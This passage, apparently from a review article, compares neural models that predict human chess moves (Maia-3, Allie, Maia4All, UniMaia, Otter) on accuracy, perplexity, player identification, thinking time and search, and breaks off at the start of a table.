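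Tang and colleagues had left past positions out of Maia-2. They thought the effect on human choices was small, and leaving them out meant the model could also handle puzzles and other positions with no game behind them. Monroe and colleagues measured the effect by training the smallest Maia-3 with different amounts of history:

| Past positions | Move-matching accuracy |
|---|---|
| 0 | 54.0% |
| 7 | 55.4% |
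| 31 | 55.4% |

Including the seven past positions adds 1.4 percentage points, slightly more than making the network nearly five times larger. The benefit shrinks steadily as players' ratings rise. Monroe and colleagues suggest that recent moves reveal something about the player, but as with the original Maia, they may also help because players are continuing a plan.

### The shared test

Scores from different papers are hard to compare unless the models are tested on the same positions. Monroe and colleagues therefore reused 884,049 positions that Zhang and colleagues had collected from 2022 Lichess blitz games to test Allie, a model that reads a game as a sequence of moves. The results also include GPT-3.5, a general-purpose language model from OpenAI.

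| Model | Accuracy | Adjustable numbers | Uses earlier moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maia, nearest network | 51.6% | 92 million in total | No |
| Maia-2 | 52.0% | 23 million | No |
| GPT-3.5 | 53.7% | 175 billion | Yes |
| Allie | 55.7% | 355 million | Yes |
| Allie with search | 55.9% | 355 million | Yes |
| Maia-3, small | 55.4% | 5 million | Yes |
| Maia-3, medium | 56.6% | 23 million | Yes |
| Maia-3, large | 57.1% | 79 million | Yes |

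The margin of error is about 0.1 percentage points for each score. Maia-3 leads Allie with search by 1.2 points, or about 10,600 positions, far more than chance would produce.

The table shows which system predicts these moves best, but not why. In the history experiment, the smallest Maia-3 still scores 54.0% without past positions, 2 points above Maia-2. That remaining difference could come from the new design, newer games, or training on blitz, since the Maia-2 that Tang and colleagues describe was trained on Rapid games. GPT-3.5's surprising lead over Maia-2 may come partly from the earlier moves, which Maia-2 never receives.

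The original Maia's networks were built to receive recent moves and lost about 3 points without them. If the test didn't supply those moves, the 51.6% in Maia's row understates what the model can do.

An overall score also hides large differences between levels. Carlson compared Maia-2 and Maia-3 on the same moves from Rapid games:

| Players' ratings | Maia-2 | Maia-3, medium | Maia-3, large |
|---|---|---|---|
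| 900–1200 | 48.7% | 51.9% | 52.1% |
| 1500–1800 | 51.3% | 54.6% | 55.1% |
| 2100–2300 | 51.8% | 56.8% | 58.8% |
| 2500–2800 | 52.0% | 58.8% | 61.2% |
| 2800 and above | 48.5% | 56.8% | 58.0% |

Maia-3's lead over Maia-2 is about 3 points among the weakest players and 9 points among those rated 2500 to 2800. The larger lead among strong players is probably due in part to Maia-2 grouping everyone rated 2000 or above into a single category. Maia-3 leads even though it trained only on blitz, so training on the same kind of game can't fully explain its advantage on the shared test.

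### Why scores from other tests aren't comparable

A model's score can change by more than the gap between rival models when the test positions change. *Temporal Conditioning for Human Behavioral Cloning in Chess*, published in November 2026, reproduces Maia-3's 57.1% and then tests it on games from May 2026, alongside a new model of the same size that also receives the clock times:

| Positions from May 2026 | Maia-3 | Model with clock times |
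|---|---|---|
| Blitz, without openings and time scrambles | 57.5% | 57.9% |
| All blitz positions | 57.0% | 57.6% |
| All positions, including Bullet and Rapid | 55.5% | 56.8% |

The new model is more accurate in every row, and its lead is smallest under the conditions Maia-3 was designed for. Maia-3's score varies by 2 points across the rows. Someone who compared its 55.5% on all positions with Allie's 55.7% on the shared test might conclude that Maia-3 and Allie are about equally accurate.

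Results can differ even on the same test set. Siu and Istead tested four of the older models on the positions collected for Allie and got 50.4% for Maia, 52.3% for Maia-2, 55.0% for GPT-3.5 and 56.4% for Allie. The order is the same as in Monroe and colleagues' table, but Maia-2 leads Maia by 1.9 points instead of 0.4. Siu and Istead's main figures probably include opening moves that the other table leaves out, and the two teams may have given the models different information.

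The shared test leaves out the first 10 moves of each game and everything after a player first has less than 30 seconds left. Carlson takes the first 10 moves to mean 20 half-moves, while *Temporal Conditioning for Human Behavioral Cloning in Chess* leaves out only 10 half-moves.

Moves made in time scrambles are fairly predictable, although the usual reason for leaving them out is that they are noisy. A model without access to the clock matched 54.2% of moves when players had more than half their time left and 56.6% when they had less than 5% left. Time usually runs short late in the game, when there are often fewer reasonable moves, so the higher figure doesn't mean that hurrying makes people more predictable. Still, the shared test leaves out many moves that a model could get right, including some in the situations where people blunder most.

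### How accurate could a model be?

People choose different moves in the same position, which limits how accurately any model can predict them. Nobody knows how close Maia-3 is to that limit. Monroe and colleagues suspect that it is near the limit for weak and average players, whose play they consider simple but inconsistent, leaving little for a better model to learn. They argue that there is more room for improvement in predicting strong players, whose moves are more consistent but harder to understand.

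Carlson's figures fit this argument. Going from the medium to the large network adds 0.2 percentage points for players rated 900 to 1200 but 2.4 points for players rated 2500 to 2800. A larger network of the same kind seems to help very little for weak players.

But the limit depends on the model's inputs. The history experiment suggests that it is higher for a model given the player's last few moves as well as the position and the rating. Past positions helped most with the weak players whose moves seem most random, so some of the apparent randomness came from missing information. The plateau therefore shows that larger networks have less and less left to learn from these inputs, but adding the clock or the player's earlier games could still improve predictions.

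Accuracy also drops for the very best players, and Monroe and colleagues leave open whether these players' moves are less predictable or Maia-3 is worse at predicting them. In Carlson's experiment, adding Stockfish's evaluations made moves by players rated above 3000 considerably easier to predict, which suggests that the model is at least part of the problem.

### What the probabilities add

Move-matching accuracy ignores how probable a model considered the move that the person played. Perplexity takes this into account. If p is the probability the model gave to the move played, then

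perplexity = e^(average of −ln p)

A model that gave every played move a probability of 25% would have a perplexity of 4, as if it were always choosing among four equally likely moves. Lower perplexity is better, and two forecasts with the same accuracy can have different perplexities. In the earlier example of the first move by players rated 2500, a forecast of 45%, 35% and 20% and one of 90%, 5% and 5% both match 45% of moves, but the first has a perplexity of 2.9 and the second 5.4.

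Tang and colleagues report a perplexity of 4.07 for Maia-2, compared with 4.67 for Maia 1900 and 5.54 for Maia 1100. These figures mean that the average probability (geometric mean) given to the played move was about 25% for Maia-2 and about 21% for Maia 1900.

Perplexity can also rank models differently than move-matching accuracy does. Among players rated up to 1600, Maia 1900 has a lower perplexity than Maia 1100 (4.44 against 5.05), although Maia 1100 matches more of their moves (51.5% against 48.5%). The two measures come from different test positions, so the comparison isn't clean, but it suggests that the network with the best top choice may not have the best probabilities.

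Siu and Istead also measure expected accuracy, the average probability a model gives to the move the human played. This equals how often a move drawn at random from the model's probabilities would match the human's. On a set of Rapid positions, Allie has higher ordinary accuracy than their model, UniMaia-Aux (56.0% against 54.9%), but lower expected accuracy (43.5% against 44.3%).

Overconfidence can raise a model's expected accuracy, so a higher score doesn't mean that its probabilities are better calibrated (closer to how often people play each move), although Siu and Istead take it as a sign that they are. In the first-move example, the correct forecast has an expected accuracy of 36.5%, and the overconfident one 43.3%. Perplexity doesn't have this flaw, since the correct frequencies always give the lowest value.

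Perplexity is also much more sensitive than accuracy to unexpected blunders. Accuracy counts any wrong prediction as one miss, but a played move that the model gave a probability of 0.1% adds about as much to the perplexity penalty as ten moves it gave 50%. A model that gives human mistakes almost no probability will therefore have poor perplexity even if it usually predicts the move played.

An average over all moves doesn't show how well a model predicts mistakes. Tang and colleagues looked separately at blunders, moves that lowered the player's win probability by at least 10 percentage points. Maia-2 tended to give these moves a higher probability than Maia 1900 did, and its advantage was clearer here than on the best moves. The comparison includes only positions where the player did blunder, so a model that overestimated the risk of blunders everywhere would also do well on it.

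## Models of individual players: are mistakes personal?

Maia-3 makes the same prediction for two players if their ratings, their opponents' ratings and the moves so far are the same. But one player might attack where the other trades queens, and they might make different mistakes. Researchers have therefore fitted separate models to individual players' games. If such a model predicts a player's mistakes better than a model of their rating band does, some of those mistakes are personal.

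### Retraining Maia on one person's games

In *Learning Models of Individual Behavior in Chess*, McIlroy-Young, Wang and colleagues (2020) built personal models for 400 Lichess players with average Blitz ratings between 1000 and 2000 and at least 20,000 games each. They fine-tuned each model, taking a network already trained on many people's games and training it further on one player's games. They let all the layers change because keeping some fixed made the results worse. It hardly mattered which of the nine Maias they started from, so they used Maia 1900 for everyone.

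The researchers had expected personal models to do no better than models of a rating band. Instead, the personal models matched 4 to 5 percentage points more moves on average than the best Maia for each player. To see how many games this takes, the team also trained models for some less active players:

| Games played | Nearest Maia | Personal model | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 52.7% | 49.7% | −3.0 |
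| 5,000 | 53.2% | 55.0% | +1.8 |
| 10,000 | 52.8% | 55.6% | +2.8 |
| 20,000 | 52.4% | 56.4% | +4.0 |
| 30,000 | 52.0% | 56.7% | +4.7 |
| 40,000 | 52.8% | 58.0% | +5.2 |

With 1,000 games, fine-tuning made the predictions worse, probably because the network learned quirks of those particular games. The number of games needed may be lower than the figure in the table, because players in the 5,000 group had a median of 2,432 training games. The paper doesn't explain the difference.

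Memorised openings can't account for the whole gain. By the 30th half-move, only 0.02% of positions had occurred in the player's training games, but the personal models predicted the player's moves better than Maia throughout the game. They predicted other people's moves worse than Maia did, so the gain doesn't come simply from extra training on Blitz. The gain persisted on games from a later month.

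### Does the gain extend to mistakes?

The personal models were more accurate than Maia at every level of move quality, from the best moves to serious blunders. McIlroy-Young and colleagues also found that when a player made a blunder that lowered their win probability by at least 10 percentage points, the personal models usually gave that move a higher probability than Maia 1900 did. The same was true when players chose the best move, so the personal models weren't simply assigning higher probabilities to blunders everywhere. Some of the advantage on blunders may still reflect players' ratings, because the comparison used Maia 1900 even for much weaker players.

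The team then used the models to identify players. They ran all 400 models on 100 games by one person and picked the model that predicted the most moves correctly. This found the right player 98.3% of the time, and 98.9% of the time when they used only the person's blunders. They conclude that mistakes may be a player's most distinctive moves.

That conclusion seems too strong, since the difference is about two players out of 400. The blunders made up roughly 35% of all moves, which is surprisingly high for losses of that size. The test appears to include openings, so someone who plays the same dubious opening in every game would be easy to recognise from moves counted as blunders. Still, it is striking that about a third of the moves identified people as well as all of them did.

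By contrast, the size of a player's errors is almost no help in identifying the player. A simple classifier that used only the centipawns lost on each move identified the player correctly at most 1.4% of the time. Players with similar ratings apparently differ much more in which moves they choose than in how many centipawns those moves lose.

Players can be identified almost perfectly even if they differ only slightly, because small differences on each move add up over many games. Suppose that 100 games contain 3,000 usable moves, and that the player's own model predicts 55% of them while another player's model predicts 50%. The player's own model then makes about 150 more correct predictions, while chance typically shifts each model's total by only about 27.

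### Identifying players without their openings

Most players repeat a few favourite openings, which makes them easy to recognise. In *Detecting Individual Decision-Making Style*, McIlroy-Young, Wang and colleagues (2022) tested how well players can be recognised without those moves. They adapted a method for recognising speakers by their voices. A network turns the moves a player made in one game into a list of 512 numbers, and the average of these lists over several games represents the player. The network is trained to make the lists from one player's games more similar to each other than to those from other players' games.

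The researchers trained the network on 63.7 million games by 16,181 players. They then tested whether it could identify each of 578 players, whose games were not in the training data, from among 2,844 candidates. The network received 100 games by the unknown player and 100 other games by each candidate, and its answer was the candidate whose average was most similar to the unknown player's. As a baseline, the researchers compared players using only the first five available moves of each game.

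| Moves available | Network | Five-move baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Whole game | 98% | 93% |
| From move 15 | 86% | 24% |

Openings alone therefore identify most players, but later moves also carry a lot of information. The network was right 93% of the time among players rated close to 1900, though that test had fewer candidates, so it recognises more than playing strength. On the 400 players from the fine-tuning study, it was right 95% of the time from move 15 onwards, compared with 55% for the personal move models.

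Dropping the first moves doesn't remove the influence of the opening, which shapes the pawn structure and decides which pieces remain. Players' averages still clustered by favourite first move when the network's input started at move 15. When the team split one player's games as White by whether they began with the king's pawn or the queen's pawn, the two averages were about as far apart as those of two different people. Some of the 86% must therefore come from the kinds of positions players reach rather than how they choose moves in those positions.

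The method was much less accurate for top players, correctly identifying 31% of them from a pool of 2,157 candidates. It had been trained only on amateurs' games, and the top players' games included some played at faster speeds, so the lower accuracy doesn't show that top players are more alike than amateurs.

#### Privacy

McIlroy-Young and colleagues warn that the same method could link a player's anonymous account to their main one. Strong players sometimes use such accounts to try out ideas in secret. Someone could also train a personal model of an opponent and practise against it. The researchers are more worried about similar methods applied to driving or phone location data, where identifying someone could do more harm.

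Players are somewhat harder to identify if they vary their openings or if there are many candidates. Accuracy fell to 54% with 41,184 candidates, and Lichess has millions of players. In the tests, the right player was always among the candidates, and each player's games came from a single account. The tests therefore don't show how well the method links two accounts on which someone deliberately plays differently.

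### Maia4All: learning from similar players

Fewer than 1% of Lichess players have played 5,000 games, which would take about 1,000 hours. *Learning to Imitate with Less* (Tang, Jiao and colleagues, 2025) introduces Maia4All, a model designed for everyone else. It builds on Maia-2 but has a separate list of 128 numbers for each player instead of one list for each rating category.

The researchers first retrained Maia-2 on very active players from every rating category, called prototypes, which taught the network to respond to differences between individuals. A second network compares a new player's moves with those of the prototypes and picks the most similar prototypes. A weighted average of their lists becomes the new player's starting list. Training then adjusts only this list to fit the player's own games and leaves the rest of the network unchanged, which reduces the risk of learning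 chance patterns from a small sample.

The test covered 110 new players, ten from each category. The table compares Maia4All with unchanged Maia-2 and with a version that skips the prototypes and fits Maia-2 directly to the player:

| Player's games | Maia-2 | Maia-2, fitted directly | Maia4All, starting from rating | Maia4All, starting from similar players |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| About 20 | 51.5% | 51.9% | 52.5% | 53.2% |
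| About 50 | 51.5% | 51.9% | 52.8% | 53.3% |
| About 200 | 51.5% | 52.0% | 53.0% | 53.5% |
| About 500 | 51.5% | 52.0% | 53.1% | 53.7% |

With 20 games, Maia4All gains about as much as the earlier method did with 5,000, which is why Tang and colleagues call it 250 times more data-efficient. But another 480 games add less than half a percentage point. A list of 128 numbers may be too short to hold much detail about a person. The earlier method, which retrained the whole network, kept improving up to 40,000 games.

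It is also unclear how much of the gain is personal. When the model started from similar players and wasn't fitted further, it matched 51.7% of moves, hardly more than Maia-2. Most of the improvement came from fitting the list to the 20 games. Some of that improvement may come from correcting a poor starting point, since the retrained network matched only 50.1% when it started from the rating alone. Testing one player's fitted list on another player with the same rating would help settle this. The results also combine all moves, so they don't show whether 20 games are enough to learn a player's typical mistakes.

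#### Champions are harder to imitate

Personal models have improved accuracy much less for elite players. In *Toward Modeling Player-Specific Chess Behaviors*, Sogliuzzo, Rautureau and Piette (2026) fitted a separate list in Maia-2 to each of 16 famous players, including Capablanca, Fischer and Kasparov. Average accuracy rose only from 45.0% to 45.5%. Alekhine's model gained 1.4 percentage points, while Larsen's lost 0.3. McIlroy-Young and colleagues also did not get their usual gains for grandmasters. They suggest that the strongest players often choose nearly the best move, so modeling human habits improves predictions less.

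Sogliuzzo and colleagues argue that move matching is a poor measure of style, because a person might reasonably choose a different move the next time, so they compared the overall mix of board changes that a player's moves produce. On this measure, adding search brought the models closer to the players, even though it cut move-matching accuracy to 26.3%. The researchers caution that search may simply have smoothed out the mix. Either way, we can learn little about a player's mistakes from a program that misses nearly three quarters of that player's moves.

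*Amadeus* (2026) applies personal lists for eight players to the newer Chessformer design. It also tries adding a personal correction to the score of each candidate move.

### UniMaia: describing a player in words

Siu and Istead's model, UniMaia, takes a description of the player instead of a collection of games. An example on its model page reads "A cautious club player is playing White." A language model turns the description into numbers, and an added network uses them to adjust the calculations of a Leela network, whose settings stay fixed.

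Some kinds of description in the prompt clearly influence UniMaia's predictions. When the prompt named an opening, the model matched 71% of the moves in a test of opening play, compared with 62% for Allie, which receives no description. The predicted moves also shift fairly smoothly as the rating in the prompt changes.

None of the tests measures whether the word "cautious" makes the play more cautious, and the training data give little reason to expect it. Siu and Istead filled 2,208 prompt templates with facts from game records, such as ratings, titles, names and openings. The records don't include how cautious a player was. One template describes a beginner who "confidently plays as White", whether or not the person played confidently. The training data therefore contain no evidence about which moves go with confidence or caution. The language model may have picked up some association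 from chess writing, but nobody has shown that it affects the moves in the right direction.

A fair test of adding "cautious" to a UniMaia prompt would use many wordings of the same description and grade the moves with a separate measure of risk. Different moves alone wouldn't be enough, because Siu and Istead found that even a full stop at the end of a prompt can noticeably change the probabilities. According to the model page, UniMaia may also ignore unfamiliar attributes or interpret them unpredictably.

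Naming a real player in the prompt doesn't clearly help predict moves either. In a test on games involving some of Lichess's most active accounts, UniMaia's prompts could include player names, while GPT-3.5's contained none. UniMaia matched 49.5% of moves and GPT-3.5 matched 47.8%, but with the first 10 half-moves excluded, GPT-3.5 led by 49.1% to 47.9%.

### How much of error is personal?

The fine-tuning study suggests that, out of every 100 moves a very active amateur plays after the opening, the Maia nearest their rating matches about 52 and a model fitted to that player matches about 56 or 57. Even the personal model therefore misses at least 43. Most of the 52 matches aren't specific to a rating band, since even for players in the 1100 band, the right Maia matches only 4 or 5 more moves than Maia 1900 does. Fitting the model to the individual then adds about the same number.

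These figures cover all moves, and the split for mistakes is less certain. If personal models add about 5 points to the 25% of serious blunders that the ordinary Maia predicts exactly, they would still miss around 70%. Some of the missed blunders are common errors that a model ranks second, and others may depend on the clock or on how tired the player is, so they aren't all random.

The personal share could also shrink as general models improve. Maia-3 beats the original Maia by 5.5 points on the shared test without using the player's identity, and what it learned may overlap with what the older network learned from fine-tuning.

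Researchers could separate personal habit from chance by looking at positions that the same player has faced many times. A mistake is personal if the player keeps making it and others of the same rating avoid it. But if the player gets the position right on some days and wrong on others, even a perfect personal model couldn't always predict the move. Tang and colleagues point out that people vary in this way, but they don't measure how much.

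## Allie: thinking time, search and live games against people

Allie, a model by Zhang and colleagues, predicts which move a person will play, how long they will think and when they will resign. It uses the predicted thinking time to set how far it looks ahead. The researchers tested it in thousands of live games against people, where each mistake a program makes affects the rest of the game.

### A game as a sequence of moves

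Allie is designed like a language model, with moves in place of words. Its vocabulary contains 1,968 moves, each written as a starting square and a destination, and resigning counts as one more possible move. The network never receives the board, so it must infer where the pieces are from the moves played so far. The sequence begins with the time control and the two players' ratings. Allie encodes each rating as a mixture of a weak and a strong player, much as Maia-3 later did.

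Zhang and colleagues started from GPT-2, an OpenAI language model with 355 million parameters, and trained it further on 91 million Lichess blitz games from 2022. Doubling the network's size raised move-matching accuracy by only 0.3 percentage points, while halving the number of training games lowered it by 1 point. The network learned the rules well enough that its most likely move was legal in practically every position from human games and in 99.9% of positions from games of random moves.

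For each position, Allie gives a probability for every move, a thinking time in seconds, and an expected result between −1 (Black wins) and 1 (White wins). The training penalty adds up the errors in all three:

−ln p + (t′ − t)² + (v′ − v)²

Here p is the probability Allie gave to the move the person played, t′ and t are the predicted and actual thinking times, and v′ and v are the predicted and actual results of the game.

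### Predicting thinking time and resignation

Allie's predicted thinking times correlate with the actual ones at 0.70, so they account for about half of the variation. Zhang and colleagues knew of no earlier chess program to compare this with. Some of the correlation is probably easy to achieve, since even a simple rule that predicts fast moves in the opening and slower ones in the middlegame would correlate with human times. Allie's input leaves out the time remaining on the clock, which limits how accurate the predictions can be.

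Allie tends to predict shorter times than people take. Zhang and colleagues suggest that its predictions are a hedge, because people play most blitz moves in under five seconds. Under the squared penalty, the best prediction is the average time. Suppose nine out of ten players recapture a piece after one second and the tenth thinks for 21 seconds. The best prediction is then three seconds, which is far too short for the slow player and too long for everyone else.

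The researchers count Allie as resigning when it gives resignation a higher probability than any legal move and the expected result for its own side is below −0.9. By this rule, it resigned in 86.4% of the positions where the person resigned and in 0.1% of the positions where the person played on.

The second figure is less impressive than it looks, because a game has many positions and at most one resignation. If half of 100 games, each 70 half-moves long, ended in resignation, Allie would resign at the same moment as the person in about 43 games, and at about seven moments when the person played on. Roughly one in seven of its resignations would therefore not match the person's, though some might be only a move or two early.

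### Do people think where it pays?

Using human thinking time to guide a program's search makes sense only if people think longer in positions where thinking helps. Russek, Acosta-Kane and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Time Spent Thinking in Online Chess Reflects the Value of Computation*, using 519 million moves from 12.5 million Lichess games. They measured the benefit of thinking as the difference in win probability between the best move Stockfish finds in a search 15 half-moves deep and the move it prefers after looking only one half-move ahead. The deep search evaluates both moves, so the benefit is zero when the two searches choose the same move.

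In one example, the shallow search has Black's queen capture a pawn. The deep search shows that this takes the queen away from Black's king and allows White a winning attack that begins with a rook sacrifice. Black should offer to trade queens instead, so a few seconds of thought could save the game.

People thought longer when the benefit was larger, in all 11 time controls. As the benefit rose from 0 to 40 percentage points of win probability, average thinking time rose by about 0.7 seconds in one-minute games and 6.7 seconds in ten-minute games, or about 1% of the starting time in both. The link was slightly stronger among higher-rated players. But it was weak for individual players, with correlations within a game mostly about 0.1 to 0.2.

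Players can't know the benefit of thinking before they have thought. Russek and colleagues therefore also estimated an expected benefit, which is high when several moves look about equally good and their values are uncertain. This estimate predicted thinking times better than the actual benefit did. It also helped predict them in positions where the first idea turned out to be best and the actual benefit was zero. The estimate still relies on the deep search to measure uncertainty, so it includes information that players don't have.

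People may slow down just because a choice feels hard, and hard choices are often the ones where thinking helps. So these results don't show that people weigh up the benefits of thinking. Either explanation would be enough to justify using human thinking time to guide a program's search.

#### Thinking for too long

People can spend more time on the right moves and still spend too much time overall. Howard (2023), in *A Check for Rational Inattention*, compared how much an extra second of thought improves the current move with how much that second would be worth if saved for later moves. If players divide their time well, the two should be equal.

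The easier part is estimating how much a player's chance of winning falls with each second used. Howard did this by modeling how that chance depends on the position and both clocks, using about 25 million moves from seven time controls that already had Stockfish evaluations.

The benefit is harder to measure because people think longest about difficult moves, so slow moves can look worse than fast ones, as they did in the endgame study. Howard compared moves by the same player, at the same point in the game and with a similar evaluation, from games with different time controls. For example, a player's twentieth move in a three-minute game might be paired with their twentieth move in a one-minute game. Players think longer in the slower game, so Howard divided the average improvement in their moves by the extra seconds to get the benefit per second.

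In games of 30 seconds, one minute and five minutes, spending another second on a move helped players only about half as much as having one second less on the clock hurt them. Howard roughly estimates that players in these games think about 40% too long on each move. The 30-second and one-minute results are still clearly statistically significant after a strict correction for the number of tests, but the five-minute result is not.

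The problem was worst among weak players. For the lowest-rated fifth in the fastest games, the harm from using another second was three to six times the estimated benefit. The highest-rated fifth showed no detectable problem at any speed. Players also thought too long when they were short of time. But poor use of time explains little of the difference in strength, because the weakest fifth made larger mistakes in 15-minute games than the strongest fifth did in 30-second games.

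In one-minute games, Lichess beeps and turns the clock red when a player has 10 seconds left. Players then moved faster, and their average error grew by about 0.4 pawns. Weaker players reacted more strongly. Howard argues that speeding up helps players because the time they save is worth more than the accuracy they lose. That seems likely given the other results, but Howard can't rule out that the beep makes some players rush too much.

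Russek and colleagues' results suggest that human thinking time is a rough but useful guide to where a program should search more. Howard found that people often think too long, but that matters less here because a program's designers can choose the total amount of search and use human times only to divide it among the moves.

### Keeping search close to human habits

In each round of search, the program follows one line of play to a new position, estimates who is winning there, and updates the values of the moves that led to it. It concentrates at first on moves that a person is likely to play, then gradually shifts towards those that turn out well.

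Maia's developers found that search made their predictions of human moves 5 to 10 percentage points less accurate. Jacob and colleagues got a small improvement by controlling how far search could move the probabilities away from Maia's. The idea is to choose new probabilities π(a) that make the following quantity as large as possible:

Σ π(a) Q(a) − λ Σ π(a) ln(π(a) / τ(a))

Q(a) is the value that search finds for move a, from −1 for a loss to 1 for a win, and τ(a) is the probability that the human move model gives it. The first sum rewards good moves. The second, known as the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the new probabilities are from the human ones, and λ sets the size of the penalty for moving away. The solution is

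π(a) proportional to τ(a) · e^(Q(a)/λ)

Ordinary tree search approximately follows a similar rule, but measures the distance in the opposite direction. Jacob and colleagues found that the exact form made little difference for their purposes.

Suppose Maia gives a tempting capture a probability of 60% and a quiet move 40%, and search finds that the quiet move is better by 0.2. With λ = 1, the quiet move's probability rises only to 45%, so the capture is still more likely. With λ = 0.2 it rises to 64%, and with λ = 0.05 to 97%. Lowering λ, which weakens the penalty, therefore removes more of the mistakes that many people make, until almost none remain.

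Jacob and colleagues tried five settings with 50 rounds of search. This table shows how often each version of Maia matched the moves of players in its own rating band:

| Penalty setting | Maia 1100 | Maia 1500 | Maia 1900 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No search | 51.1% | 52.4% | 53.2% |
| 10 (strongest) | 51.2% | 52.7% | 53.6% |
| 5 | 51.3% | 52.9% | 54.0% |
| 2 | 50.8% | 52.8% | 54.3% |
| 1 | 49.5% | 51.9% | 53.8% |
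| 0.5 (weakest) | 47.4% | 50.1% | 52.4% |

Search can therefore raise or lower accuracy depending on the penalty, so both results can be correct. Jacob and colleagues attribute the earlier loss to settings meant for a strong engine. This probably explains most of the loss, but even their weakest penalty lowered accuracy by at most 3.7 points. Other details of the search may have contributed, such as the value it assigns to moves it hasn't tried yet.

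The best penalty is weaker for stronger players, and search improves predictions of their moves more, as it does in slower games. For players rated 1900, the gain grew from 0.8 points in three-minute games to 2.2 points in games of 15 minutes plus 15 seconds a move, although the second figure comes from few games. Jacob and colleagues suggest that strong players plan more deeply and that everyone plans more when there is time. This is plausible, but any method that shifts some probability towards better moves might improve predictions for players who make fewer mistakes, so the results don't show that people search the way the program does.

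#### Searching longer where people would

Allie's search uses its own predictions of human moves and results, with a similar penalty. The number of rounds for each move is

N = c · t′, rounded down

where t′ is the predicted human thinking time. Zhang and colleagues chose c so that the average was 50 rounds. If the average predicted time were five seconds, c would be 10, and Allie would search 10 rounds for a one-second move and 200 for a 20-second one. More rounds would normally weaken the penalty, so the researchers adjusted the search to keep it constant. Otherwise Allie would depart furthest from human habits in the positions where people think longest.

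### Live games

Zhang and colleagues put four versions of Allie and a version of Maia on Lichess, where the five bots played 7,483 blitz games against 2,412 people over several weeks. The first version of Allie sampled its moves from its predicted probabilities, without search. The second ran exactly 50 rounds of search for every move, and the third averaged 50 rounds per move. These three and Maia adapted to the opponent's rating. The fourth version always played the move it predicted as most likely for a 2500-rated player, to test how strong the network could be without search.

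A program that matches its opponents' strength should score about 50% against them. The researchers sorted opponents into groups 200 rating points wide and estimated the program's rating from its score against each group. The gap is the difference between that estimate and the group's average rating.

| Program | Average gap | Largest gap | Rating against 1100s | Rating against 2500s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
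| Maia | 146 | 336 | 1251 | 2138 |
| Allie, no search | 127 | 351 | 1134 | 2136 |
| Allie, likeliest move at 2500 | 328 | 677 | 1799 | 2260 |
| Allie, fixed search | 80 | 166 | 1180 | 2318 |
| Allie, adaptive search | 49 | 95 | 1196 | 2528 |

Without search, both Maia and Allie were reasonably well matched to opponents rated below 2100 but far too weak for the best players. Against people rated above 2400, Maia scored 12.5% and Allie 11.1%. A version of Allie that always played its most likely move, instead of choosing moves with some randomness, still lost three quarters of its games at that level.

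Adaptive search had the smallest gaps, and against the strongest opponents it did much better than fixed search that used the same amount of computing on average. Zhang and colleagues conclude that looking further ahead at critical moments matters for expert play. They describe Allie as playing at grandmaster level, but a 2500 rating in Lichess blitz isn't equivalent to the 2500 tournament rating associated with that title.

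The individual figures are somewhat uncertain. If the games were spread evenly across the five programs and eight rating groups, each result would rest on about 187 games and have a standard error of about 25 rating points. Even a program that perfectly matched its opponents' strength would then show an average gap of about 20 points by chance. The results against 2500-rated players are probably even less certain, because few people play at that level.

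### What move matching misses

Allie matches 55.9% of human moves on the shared test with either fixed or adaptive search, and 55.7% without search. Yet the three versions' ratings against 2500-rated opponents range from 2136 to 2528. This comparison somewhat understates how well move matching reflects strength, because the percentages cover players of all levels and adaptive search improves accuracy mainly above 2300. But search also changed Maia 1900's strength much more than its move matching. With the best penalty setting, Maia 1900 with search matched only 1.1 percentage points more human moves than the same network without search, but scored 88% in games against it, an advantage of about 350 rating points.

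One reason is that move matching treats all wrong predictions alike. Choosing a different but equally good move counts the same as leaving the queen where the opponent can take it. One extra blunder every 40 moves lowers accuracy by at most 2.5 percentage points, but it could make the program lose most of its games against a strong player.

In move matching, every prediction also starts from a position in the human game, whatever move the program predicted before. In a live game, the program has to continue from the position its own move created, which may be unlike anything in its training data. Even if each move looks reasonable, ten of them together can make no sense as a plan.

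Live results can't replace move matching, since a weakened engine could also score 50% without making human mistakes. Zhang and colleagues therefore asked players for their impressions. Slightly more respondents strongly agreed that Allie seemed human (28.9%, compared with 24.8% for Maia), and clearly more strongly agreed that it was enjoyable to play (38.6%, compared with 27.5%). Everyone knew they were playing a program, so the survey doesn't show whether they could have told Allie apart from a person.

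Several players described behaviour that the accuracy figures don't capture. One rated 1640 said Allie resigned exactly when a person would, while another rated 1940 had never got it to resign. A player rated 2038, who faced the version without search, wrote that "the dropped piece seemed to come out of nowhere". An opponent of the adaptive version found it odd that Allie would trade pieces when already a piece behind, since people in that situation usually keep the game complicated and hope for a mistake.

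Players often complained about Allie's blunders late in the game, although its move-matching accuracy is highest there. Both can be true because late positions often have few reasonable moves, so most moves are easy to predict, but a single blunder can still decide the game.

They also complained that Allie sometimes thought for a long time when only one move made sense. One player noticed it pausing for a few seconds before capturing a rook at the end of a combination, and thought a person would have understood the combination by the previous move and captured at once. Allie predicts a new thinking time for every move, and if its prediction is close to the average, a few slow players can make it pause before an obvious capture.

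## Otter and ChessMimic: the clock and the moves before

Allie predicts how long a person will think, but its input doesn't include how much time the person has left. Two models from 2026, Otter and ChessMimic, receive both the remaining time and the latest moves of the game. Kumar S, who developed Otter, argues that past moves help because players carry momentum from one move to the next, and that the clock helps because people choose differently under time pressure. Otter's predictions improve with both inputs, but simpler explanations may account for much of the gain.

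### How Otter uses past moves and the clock

Otter has 15.3 million adjustable numbers and learned from 117 million Lichess Rapid games played in 2024. It receives the position, both players' rating categories (the same 11 as in Maia-2), the time control, the clock and the last 20 half-moves. The time left enters as a share of the starting time:

f₁ = time left / starting time

A player with five minutes left in a ten-minute game or seven and a half minutes left in a 15-minute game has an f₁ of 0.5. In the paper's formula, the second number is the seconds added per move as a share of the starting time, but in the paper's list of inputs, it is the opponent's remaining time. It is therefore unclear whether Otter receives the opponent's clock.

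A small transformer turns each past move into a list of numbers. Otter averages these lists into one summary and joins it to the numbers for the ratings, the time control and the clock. The result is a list of 640 numbers, called c here, which changes what each square of the board looks for:

q* = q + cW

Here q is the square's original query, the same kind of list that Maia-3 uses to set how much one square takes from another, and W is a grid of learned weights. Each square first uses its adjusted query to draw information from the individual past moves. The squares then exchange information with each other in four more rounds, and c adjusts their queries each time. A shortage of time can therefore change which past moves and pieces count most.

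### What history and the clock add

Kumar S tested Otter on 1.1 million positions from February 2025, with 100,000 from each rating category, and compared it with two reduced versions:

| Information | All players | Below 1100 | 1500–1599 | 1900–1999 |
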